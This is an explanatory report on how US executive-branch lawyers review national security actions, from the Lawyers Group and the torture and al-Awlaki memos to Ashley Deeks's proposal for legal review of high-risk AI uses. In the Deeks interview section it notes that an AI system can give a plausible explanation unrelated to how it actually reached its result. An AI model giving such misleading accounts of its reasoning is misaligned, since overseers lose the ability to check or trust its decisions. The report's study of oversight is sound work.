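# Internal legal review as a check on US national security uses of frontier AI

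## Who checks legality inside the national security government, and the proposal for AI

In internal legal review, executive branch lawyers examine a government action before or after officials carry it out. In the United States it is the main legal check on drone strikes and offensive cyber operations, because judges seldom rule on such actions and Congress seldom votes on them. The lawyers mostly work in secret, and their clients are the officials whose plans they examine.

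Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has proposed a similar review for the government's riskiest uses of artificial intelligence. Those uses may involve frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, which are mostly built by private companies. The proposal also covers narrower tools, such as software that scans drone footage. Whether it could work depends a good deal on who the government's lawyers are and what they can refuse.

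### The lawyers and what they can stop

Each of the large national security agencies has a general counsel, the senior lawyer who runs its legal office. The president appoints the general counsel of the Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War, and the Senate confirms the choice. The Department of War Office of General Counsel lists among the job's duties advising the Secretary, fixing the department's position on specific legal problems and resolving internal disagreements about them. These duties give the general counsel real authority over other lawyers, but the general counsel has only as much authority over operations as the Secretary grants. Under the governing statute, the U.S. Code's *General Counsel* (2021), the general counsel performs such functions as the Secretary prescribes, so the Secretary can decide whether to establish a legal veto over strikes.

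Judge advocates, the uniformed military lawyers who advise commanders, have a protection that the Defense Department's civilian lawyers lack. Under a rule Congress added to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* in 2004, no officer or employee of the department may interfere with an Army judge advocate's independent legal advice to a commander. The rule does not require the commander to follow that advice, and it restrains only people inside the department, not the White House.

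The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) comes closest to being able to stop an action. OLC says it advises the president and every executive agency, typically on hard questions or when two agencies disagree, and reviews all proposed executive orders for form and legality. By custom, officials treat its opinions as binding. OLC's own practice shows that this depends on consent. When the president cannot freely remove the head of an agency, OLC will issue an opinion only if the agency first agrees in writing to follow it.

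That practice appears in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), a memo to the office's attorneys. It also requires them to give their best understanding of the law, even if the answer gets in the way of what the administration wants to do. This is the best-view standard. A weaker test, the legally available standard, requires only a plausible legal argument for what the client wants to do. Robert Bauer, once President Obama's White House counsel, questioned in 2018 whether the best-view standard should bind OLC, and Mary DeRosa, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, defended it in a reply.

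If OLC concludes that a plan is unlawful, the agency will normally drop it. But OLC mostly waits to be asked, and it avoids giving opinions on past conduct. The Attorney General and the president also outrank it. Executive Order 14215 (White House, 2025) made their legal opinions binding on every executive branch employee and barred employees from advancing a contrary reading as the position of the United States without authorization.

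Presidents had settled legal disputes themselves before that order. In 2011, lawyers from the White House, the State Department, the Justice Department and the Pentagon disagreed over whether President Obama had to end or scale back the military intervention in Libya, which Congress had not authorized. Obama decided the question himself. Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor who worked in the Pentagon general counsel's office in 2014 and 2015, observes in *National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era* (2021) that the public would have known little of the argument without the reporting of one journalist, Charlie Savage. She also thinks outsiders overrate OLC. It has always been one office among several in national security. Agencies have relied on it less since the scandal over its memos approving torture under President George W. Bush, partly because its opinions so often become public.

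The lawyer nearest to the decision is the legal adviser of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and military policy. The Clinton White House's *Legal Advisor* describes an office that counseled the president and the National Security Advisor and worked closely with the agencies' general counsels and the Justice Department. The adviser also convened the Lawyers Group, an informal body of senior lawyers from several agencies. Under the current arrangement, which President Trump set out in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), the adviser is both a deputy to the White House counsel and the National Security Advisor's own lawyer. The adviser may attend meetings of the council and its cabinet-level committee as a non-voting adviser, unless a meeting is restricted, but is not on the regular invitation list for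 the deputies' committee, which prepares issues for the cabinet.

All of these lawyers can object, and some can bind an agency, but none has the legal power to halt an operation the president has decided to carry out.

### Why courts and Congress seldom decide

This matters more because, as Hathaway shows, judges rarely review the question later. Courts dismiss national security cases because the plaintiff has no standing (no sufficient personal injury to sue over), because the dispute is a "political question" for the elected branches, or because a hearing would expose state secrets. Members of Congress had sued eight times under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits how long a president may use force without authorization, and judges dismissed all eight suits without ruling on the merits. In 2016 a federal court also dismissed a serving officer's challenge to the legal basis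 of the campaign against the Islamic State. Congress has reason to stay away too, because voting for a war that goes badly hurts members politically, while not voting leaves the blame with the president. At the end of 2020, only 18 of 100 senators and 57 of 435 representatives had been in office when Congress passed the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq, the last of its kind.

The main exceptions are detention and surveillance, and Hathaway accepts that the argument is weaker for the surveillance of Americans, where a special court approves applications. In detention cases, courts accepted the Obama administration's reading of the 2001 authorization for the use of force as a basis for holding prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The administration then used the same reading to decide whom it could kill. Courts declined to review that use, but their detention rulings made it seem judicially approved.

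For most uses of force, the executive's own lawyers are, in Hathaway's phrase, "both the first and last word". OLC acknowledges in its 2010 memo that courts are unlikely to resolve many of the questions it receives, and that its advice may in effect be final. Hathaway objects to an institutional arrangement in which the same branch of government both acts and judges whether the action was lawful. Her objection does not depend on the lawyers acting in bad faith.

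### The double black box

Deeks starts from the same weakness and considers what AI adds to it. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay written ahead of her 2025 book, she describes two layers of concealment, one inside the other. The outer layer is classification, which hides national security decisions from the public and much of Congress. The inner layer is the AI system, because its users, and often its programmers, cannot tell why it made a particular recommendation.

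Deeks worked inside the outer layer as deputy legal adviser at the NSC in 2021 and 2022. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), an interview published by Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, she points out that this layer is uneven. A Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets, for example, may know nothing about a concurrent counterterrorism operation.

Deeks wants to protect four "public law values": legality, competence, accountability and justification (officials must give reasons for what they do). She deliberately chose values that concern how the government acts rather than what it should do. She thought people who would never agree on whether to build a given surveillance tool might still agree that officials should use it lawfully and answer for the results.

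*Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book published by the Miller Center, describes specific difficulties that government lawyers face in checking legality. A lawyer may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a system, and therefore whether any of it was collected without a required warrant. It may also be unclear whether the government may use a machine at all if a treaty or statute assumes that a human will make the judgment. Deeks expects influence to shift from lawyers to engineers, who build values into a system when they choose which outcomes it should favor.

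In the interview, Deeks describes an experiment that illustrates the point with a much simpler law. Lisa Shay and colleagues divided 52 programmers into three groups and asked them to write software that would detect speeding in real driving data. One group was to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. The programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether two offenses a few miles apart counted once or twice, and whether a few seconds over the limit counted at all. The law of armed conflict will leave far more to the programmer's judgment than a speed limit does.

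The excerpt's evidence on competence is more anecdotal. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, interviewed numerous officials who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Accountability suffers from what Deeks calls "double unaccountability". After a drone strike that kills civilians, observers may not know whether the CIA or the military carried it out. If the strike involved an AI system, they may also not know whether the operator, the agency that bought the system or the company that trained it was at fault. Justification has a similar problem, because officials can already decline to explain a decision on the grounds that it is secret, and if AI informed the decision, they may have no explanation to give.

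Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer who conducted the interview, raised two objections. The first was that humans are black boxes too, and often give false accounts of their own motives without knowing it. Deeks agreed, but replied that Congress can call in a cabinet secretary and keep asking questions until the answers become coherent, which is harder to do with a machine. The second objection, more awkward for any scheme of legal review, was that oversight by lawyers or legislators may give access to the outer box but not the inner one. Deeks conceded that it probably cannot reach the inner box directly. She hopes that officials who expect to be asked "why this target?" will insist on systems that can offer some answer. That incentive works only if somebody with power keeps asking. Even then, Deeks noted, a system can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to how it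 reached its result.

### The proposal, and the AI uses it would cover

Deeks's remedy has many parts, including a statute modelled on the one for covert action. The part that concerns the executive's lawyers is an interagency process to review high-risk AI tools, which she writes in Just Security that the executive should set up whether or not Congress legislates. It could follow the processes that Presidents Obama and Biden established for targeted killing and, reportedly, for offensive cyber operations, though the cyber process is largely secret. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos 2026) summarizes a March 2026 lecture in which Deeks still recommended this kind of self-regulation. The obvious place to establish such a process was President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, which President Trump replaced a few months after the lecture.

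By high-risk tools Deeks mainly means those that can kill people or lead to their detention, along with cyber tools that could start a conflict. Three kinds of use show the range:

- Nominating targets. The Pentagon uses computer vision to pick out threatening activity, and ultimately possible targets, in thousands of hours of drone footage. A person may still approve the strike, but software has chosen what that person looks at.
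- Autonomous cyber operations. A defensive tool may have to respond faster than any human could. Deeks's fear is that American and foreign tools could clash and escalate into armed conflict without anyone having decided to fight, much as trading algorithms can produce a flash crash.
- Flagging people for detention or surveillance. An agency might use AI to sift intelligence and name suspects, then rely on the result to hold someone or to ask the surveillance court for a warrant. Here a judge may at least get to ask how the system arrived at the name.

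How much a legal review can change depends largely on when it happens. Deeks wants lawyers involved before engineers start to build, when it is still possible to change the data a system learns from or drop the idea. She doubts that this happens now, especially as agencies buy many of their tools from private companies, and she fears that lawyers will end up on what she calls "cleanup duty". She also suspects that AI will shift power toward the agencies that use it most, such as the Pentagon and the CIA, and away from State, Justice and the Treasury, though she calls this a hypothesis without direct evidence. If she is right, the departments best placed to object in an interagency review, because they are outside the operation, will be the ones that least understand the tool.

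### Three questions for each case

Deeks offers the existing processes as models, so the natural way to test the idea is to look at their record. The cases below involve different weapons and legal bases, and the public knows more about some than others, but the same three questions apply to all of them.

The legal reasoning might be visible to a handful of cleared lawyers, the other agencies, some committees of Congress, or everyone. OLC presumes that it should publish its significant opinions, but it makes an exception for classified ones, which include much of the work relevant here.

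Accountability for a legal review depends on whether a named person had to defend the reasoning afterwards, and to whom. A lawyer may have signed an opinion, or a group may have agreed on a position for which no individual is responsible.

A legal review that approves every plan may mean that the planners were careful, or that the lawyers deferred to policymakers instead of using their own judgment. Refusals are also harder to find than approvals. When OLC advises against a plan and the agency abandons it, the office may keep the advice confidential so that officials continue to consult it early, and there is no strike or operation for a reporter to ask about. The lawyers may therefore have objected even in a case with no known refusal.

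## The Lawyers Group: review by consensus

The Obama administration came closest to the interagency legal review that Deeks recommends. It sent almost every new question of national security law to the Lawyers Group, largely because a few chosen lawyers had written secret opinions after September 11, 2001, that permitted brutal interrogations and warrantless wiretapping.

### The closed circle after 2001

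President Bush's White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, took many of the important questions away from the lawyers who would normally have handled them and gave those questions to a group of five that called itself the War Council: Gonzales himself, his deputy Timothy Flanigan, the vice president's counsel David Addington, the Pentagon's general counsel Jim Haynes, and John Yoo, a deputy at OLC. Hathaway describes how they shut out their colleagues. John Bellinger, the NSC legal adviser, sometimes did not know that OLC had issued an opinion, and when he called a meeting about the Geneva Conventions, Haynes refused to attend. William Taft IV, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote to Yoo in January 2002 that a draft opinion on Taliban prisoners rested on false premises. Taft later said that, as a result, "they cut me out of the loop". The Lawyers Group kept meeting in these years, but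 mostly to review covert actions.

The interrogation opinions began in April 2002, when the CIA asked OLC about the limits of the law against torture. The agency was holding Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it described as one of al-Qaeda's highest-ranking members. On August 1 Jay Bybee, then the head of OLC, signed two memos in reply. In one, Yoo had reasoned that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure, impaired bodily function or death, and that mental harm had to last for months or even years. Yoo and Bybee drew partly on statutes about medical benefits to define "severe pain". Yoo signed a further memo, for the Pentagon, in March 2003.

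Even fewer lawyers knew about the wiretapping. In the weeks after the attacks, Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept international communications without a court order if there was a reasonable basis to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliate. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five departments and agencies, describes a legal review about every 45 days. OLC read a summary of current threats, judged whether they still justified warrantless searches, and advised the Attorney General on whether to certify the president's order. The CIA analysts who wrote the summary did not at first know what it was for, and a CIA official added a closing paragraph that had originally come from the White House. No law required the certification. Gonzales told the inspectors general that it reassured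 the NSA and the companies that cooperated, and that it would be politically useful if Congress or an inspector general examined the program.

*Terrorist Surveillance Program Unplugged* quotes the inspectors' finding that Yoo was the only OLC lawyer with access to the program until early 2003 and that he dealt directly with the White House. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* that only two other Justice Department officials had access in the early years. One of them, Attorney General John Ashcroft, approved the program for two and a half years under a "misimpression" of what the NSA was doing.

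The opinions began to lose support once other lawyers read them. Yoo's successors found deficiencies in his surveillance analysis, and in 2004 the Justice Department balked at approving another extension of the surveillance program. The White House counsel certified it instead, officials at Justice and the FBI considered resigning, and the White House agreed to modify the program. Jack Goldsmith, who had succeeded Bybee at OLC, withdrew the interrogation memos and resigned under pressure in July 2004. Ashcroft then reauthorized the interrogation methods in a one-paragraph opinion. In January 2009 OLC disowned propositions in several of its opinions from 2001 to 2003, and a week later Obama revoked all the legal guidance on interrogation that the Bush administration had issued since the attacks.

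The Justice Department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, opened an inquiry into the memos in October 2004, after newspapers had revealed them and a congressman had asked for an investigation. In July 2009 it concluded that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct in writing them. Government Accountability Project's *Senate Judiciary Committee Testimony* (2010) quotes its finding that Bybee had acted in "reckless disregard of his duty to exercise independent legal judgment". The office planned to notify the state bars, which could have led to disbarment, according to Mother Jones's *OPR* (2010).

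In *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (2010), David Margolis, a senior Justice Department official who had decided such disputes since the 1990s, overruled the ethics office's findings against Yoo and Bybee. He reasoned that under the office's own rules misconduct meant breaking a known and unambiguous standard, and that the office had failed to identify one. The office had not applied those rules in its first two drafts. Margolis refused to let it refer the two men to the bar, but made clear that he was not endorsing their work. Balkinization's *Justice Department Will Not Punish Yoo* (2010) points out that he faulted the office for choosing too high a standard, yet still thought both men had let the department down. He concluded that they had shown "poor judgment", and called Yoo's case a "close question". He also feared that ideology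 had clouded Yoo's view of what a lawyer owes an institutional client, according to Truthout's *DOJ Report on Torture Memo*. By then Bybee was a federal appeals judge and Yoo was a law professor at Berkeley.

OLC first wrote down its best practices in 2005, after Bybee had signed the memos. Margolis's reasoning suggests that a department will struggle to discipline its lawyers under a standard that nobody stated beforehand, and the Lawyers Group never stated one.

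### How a question moved through the group

The Lawyers Group had two origins. President George H. W. Bush created a legal working group for covert action on his last full day in office, in January 1993. Under President Clinton, the chief lawyers of State, the Pentagon and OLC also met informally, at first about war powers. Their talks became part of the policy process after a meeting of deputies from the various departments came to a halt when one participant announced that his lawyer considered an option illegal. Sandy Berger, who was chairing the meeting, told the NSC legal adviser, Alan Kreczko, to sort out legal problems in advance from then on. This gave the lawyers influence by involving them early, and it kept policymakers from first learning of legal objections during meetings.

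The Obama administration merged the two gatherings. Suppose that in 2014 officials on the Pentagon's Syria desk wanted to do something new. A lawyer in the general counsel's office who covered Syria spoke to them at least once a day and could settle most questions, because most proposals raised no new legal issues. A difficult question went up to the general counsel, who could take it to the Lawyers Group. Sometimes a question reached several agencies' lawyers at once, because an NSC committee was about to discuss the proposal and each lawyer had a client attending.

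The NSC legal adviser convened the group. Its other regular members were the general counsels of the Pentagon, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence; the legal advisers to the State Department and to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and the head of OLC. Treasury or Homeland Security sent a lawyer when needed. *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight*, a Just Security article by two former government lawyers, says that State generally leads on international law and Justice on the Constitution.

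Members increasingly met by secure video. The Situation Room holds about thirty people, so each agency could bring only two or three lawyers to a meeting in person. By video, the Pentagon typically brought six to ten. The camera rarely showed all of them, and they could mute the microphone and talk among themselves while someone else spoke. Members exchanged drafts by email, usually on Top Secret systems. Policy papers for the committee meetings sometimes arrived only hours beforehand.

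If the members could agree, they wrote a non-paper, so called to stress its informality. It was usually a few single-spaced pages with a subject line and a handful of legal citations. It named no author or recipient and often had no date. The first footnote might say that lawyers from the member agencies had concurred, without naming them. To get everyone's agreement, the drafters kept to the main conclusions and left out details that might divide the members.

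The legal adviser took this agreed view to the Deputies Committee, made up of each department's second-ranking officials. If the deputies approved the plan, it went to the Principals Committee, which consists mainly of cabinet members, and then to the NSC itself, chaired by the president. The lawyers refined their advice at each stage as the plan changed. When they had concerns, they suggested ways to address them while still achieving what the principals wanted. The group rarely overruled an agency.

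### Libya and the retreat from signed opinions

Non-papers were also attractive because they might escape requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand government records. By then, OLC's formal opinions had begun to cause trouble.

In 2011 Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, wrote an opinion on the intervention in Libya, and the administration released it within two weeks. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", or into situations where hostilities are clearly imminent. The president must then end the forces' involvement after sixty days unless Congress approves it. Krass appeared to assume that Libya involved actual or imminent hostilities. The administration later concluded that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities" and that the sixty-day limit therefore did not apply.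 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this reading before a Senate committee in June.

Obama had to settle this dispute himself because the lawyers could not agree. A group that works by consensus cannot resolve a split on its own, and OLC, which would usually settle such a disagreement, was one of the parties. The dispute was also embarrassing, since anyone could compare the later position with Krass's signed opinion.

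Hathaway thinks that this embarrassment, together with the court-ordered release of OLC's memo on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, made agencies warier of asking for formal opinions and OLC more reluctant to write them. She admits that nobody can document the effect with certainty. The Justice Department had argued in court that disclosure would discourage agencies from seeking written advice. If she is right, the pressure for openness led the government to put its reasoning in a form that is harder for outsiders to obtain.

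### Hathaway's diagnosis

Almost no other academic work describes the Lawyers Group, so most of what outsiders know about its procedure comes from Hathaway's time at the Pentagon and her interviews with lawyers from four administrations. She considers the Obama-era process much better than the one before it. She criticizes the effects of secrecy and the need for consensus on the work of conscientious lawyers.

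Secrecy allows the law to drift. When the group faced a new question, it relied on its own earlier conclusions, which it had also reached in secret. An early decision might go slightly beyond accepted doctrine and the next slightly beyond that, and no judge or scholar could object. Hathaway compares the resulting law to the birds of the Galápagos, which evolved into unfamiliar forms because they were isolated. The government's private reading of international law can end up so different from its allies' reading that they find it hard to cooperate.

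The public saw only pieces of the legal reasoning. Between 2010 and 2016, senior officials gave nine substantial speeches on national security law. Several agencies vetted each text, and a speech was notable if it clarified even one or two new points. Officials also announced conclusions at press conferences and hearings, usually without the arguments behind them. Outside experts had to reconstruct the rest from these statements and from hints by former colleagues.

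Hathaway cannot lay out a chain of precedents that are secret. The clearest drift in her account concerns the War Powers Resolution, and much of it happened in public. In 1993 the Clinton administration told Congress that the sixty-day clock had not started in Somalia, because the fighting was "intermittent" rather than "sustained". Clinton's lawyers also accepted that the clock could restart with each operation in the same place, and that funding an operation could count as authorizing it. The previous administration would have rejected both arguments. The Libya position looks like another step in the same direction. Members of Congress protested at the time of Somalia, but it made little difference. So publicity may not be enough to stop this kind of drift, although it lets people see it and argue about it.

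The need for consensus is in principle a strong check, since any agency can hold up a legal position and no rogue lawyer can act alone. But the group usually had to reach some answer before the policymakers met. A lawyer with doubts knew that pressing them could leave everyone without an answer, and so might raise them only tentatively or drop them quickly. Agencies could also support the same conclusion for different reasons, which made a non-paper a poor basis for the next case. Hathaway's evidence is her own experience and psychological research on dissent in groups. She has no count of the objections lawyers held back, and one would be hard to make. Members did sometimes disagree openly and hold their ground, as they did over Libya.

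Lawyers could also avoid a disagreement by saying nothing. In the Clinton years, the informal group deferred to the agency most directly concerned. When NATO intervened in Kosovo in 1999, the group therefore left the question of international law to the State Department, whose lawyers could not agree on a legal basis. The United States went ahead without offering one, and a lawyer involved recalled a decision to "mumble" rather than announce a new doctrine.

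Hathaway's last criticism concerns the test the lawyers applied. OLC works under the best-view standard and supports it by sometimes seeking written and oral arguments from agencies that disagree. The Lawyers Group had no such rule or procedure. Each member worked for the head of an agency that often wanted to take the action under review. Lawyers in that position can easily slide from the best-view standard to the legally available standard.

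Some lawyers openly preferred the weaker test. James E. Baker, NSC legal adviser from 1997 to 2000, argued that a government lawyer's task is to identify the lawful options. He considered even choosing the better of two available arguments a matter of "legal policy", which the lawyer should distinguish from law. This keeps lawyers from passing off their preferences as legal limits. But the range of available arguments expands over time, as it has under the War Powers Resolution. Mary DeRosa, who held the same post under both Clinton and Obama, told Hathaway that the boundary is very hard to find and that "you can persuade yourself of a lot of things".

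Nobody had to answer for the result because it was unsigned. The ethics office was able to investigate Yoo and Bybee, which it did for nearly five years, because they had signed the interrogation memos. An investigator with an undated non-paper would first have to find out who wrote it.

### A change of standard before the Iraq war

Watching American lawyers change their standard is difficult, so Hathaway turns to Britain. In 2009 Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced an inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war. Sir John Chilcot, who led the inquiry, published its findings in 2016 along with much of the government's legal correspondence.

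The central legal question was whether Britain could join the invasion without a new resolution from the UN Security Council. The attorney general, Lord Peter Goldsmith, had maintained for months that it could not. On January 30, 2003, he wrote to Prime Minister Tony Blair that the "correct legal interpretation" of the latest resolution, 1441, was that it did not authorize force without a further decision by the council. A few days later he rebuked the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, for refusing to accept the same advice from the Foreign Office's legal adviser. He told Straw that the government's lawyers had to give advice they honestly considered correct.

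Lord Goldsmith then flew to the United States and met several senior officials, including Gonzales, Taft and National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice. He recalled that they spoke "with absolutely one voice". On February 12, the day after he got home, he told a junior colleague that there was a "reasonable case" for reading Resolution 1441 as reviving an older authorization to use force against Iraq. He put this in writing on March 7, adding that a second resolution would be the safest course. When the military and a senior government lawyer pressed him for something more definite, he took a firmer position.

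Lord Goldsmith told the inquiry that by a reasonable case he meant one he would be content to argue in court with a reasonable prospect of success. It might lose, and someone could reasonably hold the opposite view. He had not instinctively favored this test, but others had stressed to him that Britain had gone to war over Kosovo on the basis of a reasonable case, and he treated that as a precedent.

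The wording of Resolution 1441 did not change between January 30 and February 12, but Lord Goldsmith had heard new arguments about its meaning and was asking an easier question. Hathaway believes the easier question helped change his answer, but acknowledges that it is hard to be certain. The inquiry could trace the change because a named official had put his advice in dated letters.

In the same episode, Straw thought that international law was less certain because no court was likely to rule on the invasion. Sir Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, concluded instead that a lawyer has to be more scrupulous when no judge will correct a mistake. His colleague Elizabeth Wilmshurst agreed. Wood's reasoning also applies to the Lawyers Group, because judges almost never review its conclusions.

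### Whether the lawyers ever said no

John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser and later director of the CIA, told Charlie Savage that he had "never found a case" in which the group's legal interpretations stopped the administration from doing something it thought was in the country's best interests. Taken literally, this would mean that the most elaborate legal review any administration had run never blocked anything that mattered to Brennan, one of its main clients.

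Hathaway notes that lawyers may have ruled out some options before those options reached Brennan. This is plausible because agency lawyers talked to policy officials every day and the group tried to resolve problems before the deputies met. Brennan would not remember lawyers stopping a plan that had already been dropped at the Syria desk, so his remark is weak evidence that the lawyers gave in. It is also no evidence that they resisted, and early filtering of this kind leaves little for an outsider to check.

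The lawyers said no at least once. When Savage asked Ben Rhodes, another Obama aide, for an example of something the administration wanted to do but didn't because its lawyers said it would be illegal, Rhodes could name only one. The United States was holding Ali Musa Daqduq, a senior figure in the Lebanese group Hezbollah, in Iraq on suspicion of involvement in attacks on US troops. Brennan wanted to bring him to the United States for prosecution, but the lawyers said this would be illegal without Iraq's consent, which Iraq did not give. The administration handed Daqduq over to Iraqi custody, and he was later released.

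So Brennan's "never" was too strong, and the lawyers' objection had real consequences for the policymakers. Hathaway finds it significant that the case involved detention, the area where courts have most consistently been willing to rule. On that reading, the lawyers were firm because they could imagine a judge asking the same question. One case cannot prove this explanation, but it fits the rest of her argument. If it is right, the group's record on drone strikes and cyber operations is harder to predict from this case.

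### The defense of internal checks

Several scholars and former officials think critics underrate the controls inside the executive branch. In *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), Neal Katyal argued that the bureaucracy can supply some of the checks that Congress no longer does. Agencies with overlapping responsibilities contest each other's claims, civil service protections let career officials object without losing their jobs, and reporting requirements force officials to explain themselves. The Lawyers Group is a good example because it puts the State Department, which is concerned with treaties, in the same meeting as the Pentagon and the CIA.

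Jack Goldsmith went further in *Power and Constraint* (2012), arguing that less visible legal and political forces had made the presidency unusually accountable after 2001. These forces operate both inside and outside government, and the career lawyer who objects is only one of them. Goldsmith's own time at OLC is good evidence for part of this view, because he withdrew the interrogation memos while serving as a political appointee in the administration that had issued them. It also suggests that much can depend on who holds the job.

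Hathaway accepts that such constraints exist but denies that they are sufficient. Political checks work poorly when the decision is secret, and many of the people American force kills have no vote or standing in the United States. Customs also last only as long as a president wants them to. She wants the Lawyers Group to adopt the best-view standard and assign someone to argue the other side, but her main proposals would strengthen Congress and the courts.

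The best-view standard has its own critics. Bauer doubts that anyone has a fully coherent idea of what the "best view" is, and warns that lawyers who claim to have it may really be arguing about policy. He would instead ask for legal positions based on reasonable readings that the lawyer holds in good faith. This standard is more demanding than a search for any plausible argument, but it allows for hard questions of war and peace that seldom have one clearly correct answer.

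DeRosa (2018), in *National Security Lawyering*, defends the best view as a "regulative ideal", a goal that guides lawyers' work even if they cannot always be sure of reaching it. The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both reject an anything-goes approach. The British example somewhat favors DeRosa, though, because a standard that several answers can satisfy is least useful when the client badly wants one of them. Lord Goldsmith, an able lawyer, applied the "reasonable case" test in apparent good faith, and although the test was a serious one, it still let him change his answer from no to yes in two weeks.

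### The group since 2025

The NSC process that the group served has largely stopped. The White House sent home 160 career NSC staff on the third day of President Trump's second term, according to *The Purge* (2026) by Julia Curlee, a former NSC official who lost her post in April 2025. Regular meetings of assistant secretaries, the level below the deputies, ended and have not resumed. Principals still meet, but with less preparation. An official quoted in Axios's *Trump, Rubio take aim at National Security Council's "Deep State"* (2025) described the lifting of sanctions on Syria as "complete reverse workflow", in which the president announced what he wanted and cabinet members told their deputies to get it done. A non-paper was useful because it reached officials before they decided, so it has no obvious place in a process that starts with the president's decision.

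By the summer of 2025 the NSC's full-time legal staff of about half a dozen was gone too. The White House had dismissed the legal adviser, Paul Ney, in May. In *White House blew past legal concerns in deadly strikes on drug boats*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald, former officials said Ney was among the lawyers who had questioned the legality of lethal strikes on drug traffickers. According to Curlee, the same shake-up folded Ney's position into the White House Counsel's Office. A senior official told the Post that more lawyers were working on NSC matters than before, though they may also have other duties.

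Some form of interagency review survived. The same official said a "restricted interagency lawyers group" met before the strikes on suspected drug boats. Its eight members were four political appointees and four career lawyers, two of them in uniform. Charles Young, the nominee for Army general counsel, gave a similar account in Senate testimony, which the ACLU quotes in *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes* (2025). He said OLC's opinion on the strikes came out of an interagency working group that included the White House and several agencies.

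According to the anonymous official, the eight lawyers had "unanimously concluded" that the strikes were "a legally available option for the president", and OLC's opinion "memorialized" their decision. This summary may not match the wording of the classified opinion. If it does, a smaller group reached a consensus using the weaker test, and OLC, which has a formal duty to give its best view, then wrote that answer down. The unanimity is also hard to interpret because the White House had already removed at least one lawyer who objected.

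The title of NSC legal adviser was still in use on December 23, 2025, when OLC addressed to its holder a 22-page opinion on the coming operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The administration released a redacted version the following month. Associated Press' *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) reported that the opinion supported the plan on the grounds that it would serve important national interests and fall short of war in the constitutional sense. Just Security read the opinion more closely and found that OLC had been unusually reticent, setting out the arguments for the operation's constitutionality but leaving the president to decide whether they were right.

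## Drone strikes: the al-Awlaki memo and the presidential rules

It took almost four years and a court order for the government to release its lawyers' reasoning on the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen, compared with about a month for the Maduro operation. The al-Awlaki case still gives the public its best view of how executive branch lawyers review a drone strike, because outsiders can read the opinion, two judges' responses to the killing and the standing rules that followed.

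### How the lawyers approved the killing

Al-Awlaki was born in New Mexico, moved to Yemen in 2004 and became a leader of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner with 289 passengers on board as it approached Detroit. Abdulmutallab told the FBI that al-Awlaki had approved the attack, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014). The government never publicly charged al-Awlaki with a crime.

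The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) wrote its first known opinion on the al-Awlaki case on February 19, 2010. *Lethal Operation Against Shaykh Anwar Aulaqi* (2010) concluded that a strike would violate neither the ban on assassination in Executive Order 12333 nor any constitutional limit arising from his US citizenship. The short opinion relied on facts "as represented by" the CIA, which wanted to carry out the strike. The military may already have been hunting him by then. The Washington Post had reported in January that he was on a shortlist of US citizens whom the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the military's elite counterterrorism force, could kill or capture. If that was right, either OLC had given earlier advice that nobody has disclosed, or the military listed him without OLC's advice.

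The first opinion also had a gap. In 2013 the New York Times reported that David Barron and Martin Lederman, who wrote the opinion, became uneasy after reading a legal blog about a statute they had not properly addressed. The statute makes it a crime for one American to murder another abroad. If the report is right, an outsider with no clearance had spotted a problem that the secret review had missed.

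On July 16, Barron, then the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, signed a 41-page replacement, *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010). He began with the murder statute, section 1119 of the federal criminal code, and explained that it takes its definition of murder from older laws that prohibit only "unlawful" killing. Barron read that word as leaving room for traditional justifications, including public authority, which can make an act lawful for an official on duty even though it would be a crime for anyone else. The usual example is a police officer who speeds after a suspect, and another is a soldier who kills an enemy in battle.

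Barron found no sign that Congress had wanted to remove this justification. Congress passed section 1119 in 1994, after an American suspected of murdering an American teacher in South Korea returned to the United States, where federal prosecutors had no jurisdiction. Barron argued that Congress was closing that loophole and was not thinking about military operations.

Barron then had to show that the strike would be a lawful act of war. In 2001 Congress had authorized force against the organizations responsible for the September 11 attacks. Barron wrote that a decision-maker "could reasonably conclude" that AQAP was part of al-Qaeda or fighting alongside it. The Supreme Court had held in Hamdi v. Rumsfeld (2004) that the same authorization let the military detain a citizen who had joined the Taliban, and Barron extended this to killing. Yemen was far from the main fighting in Afghanistan,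 and he acknowledged that there was little precedent on how far such a war could spread. He argued that it could extend to a new place if an organized enemy was planning attacks from a base there.

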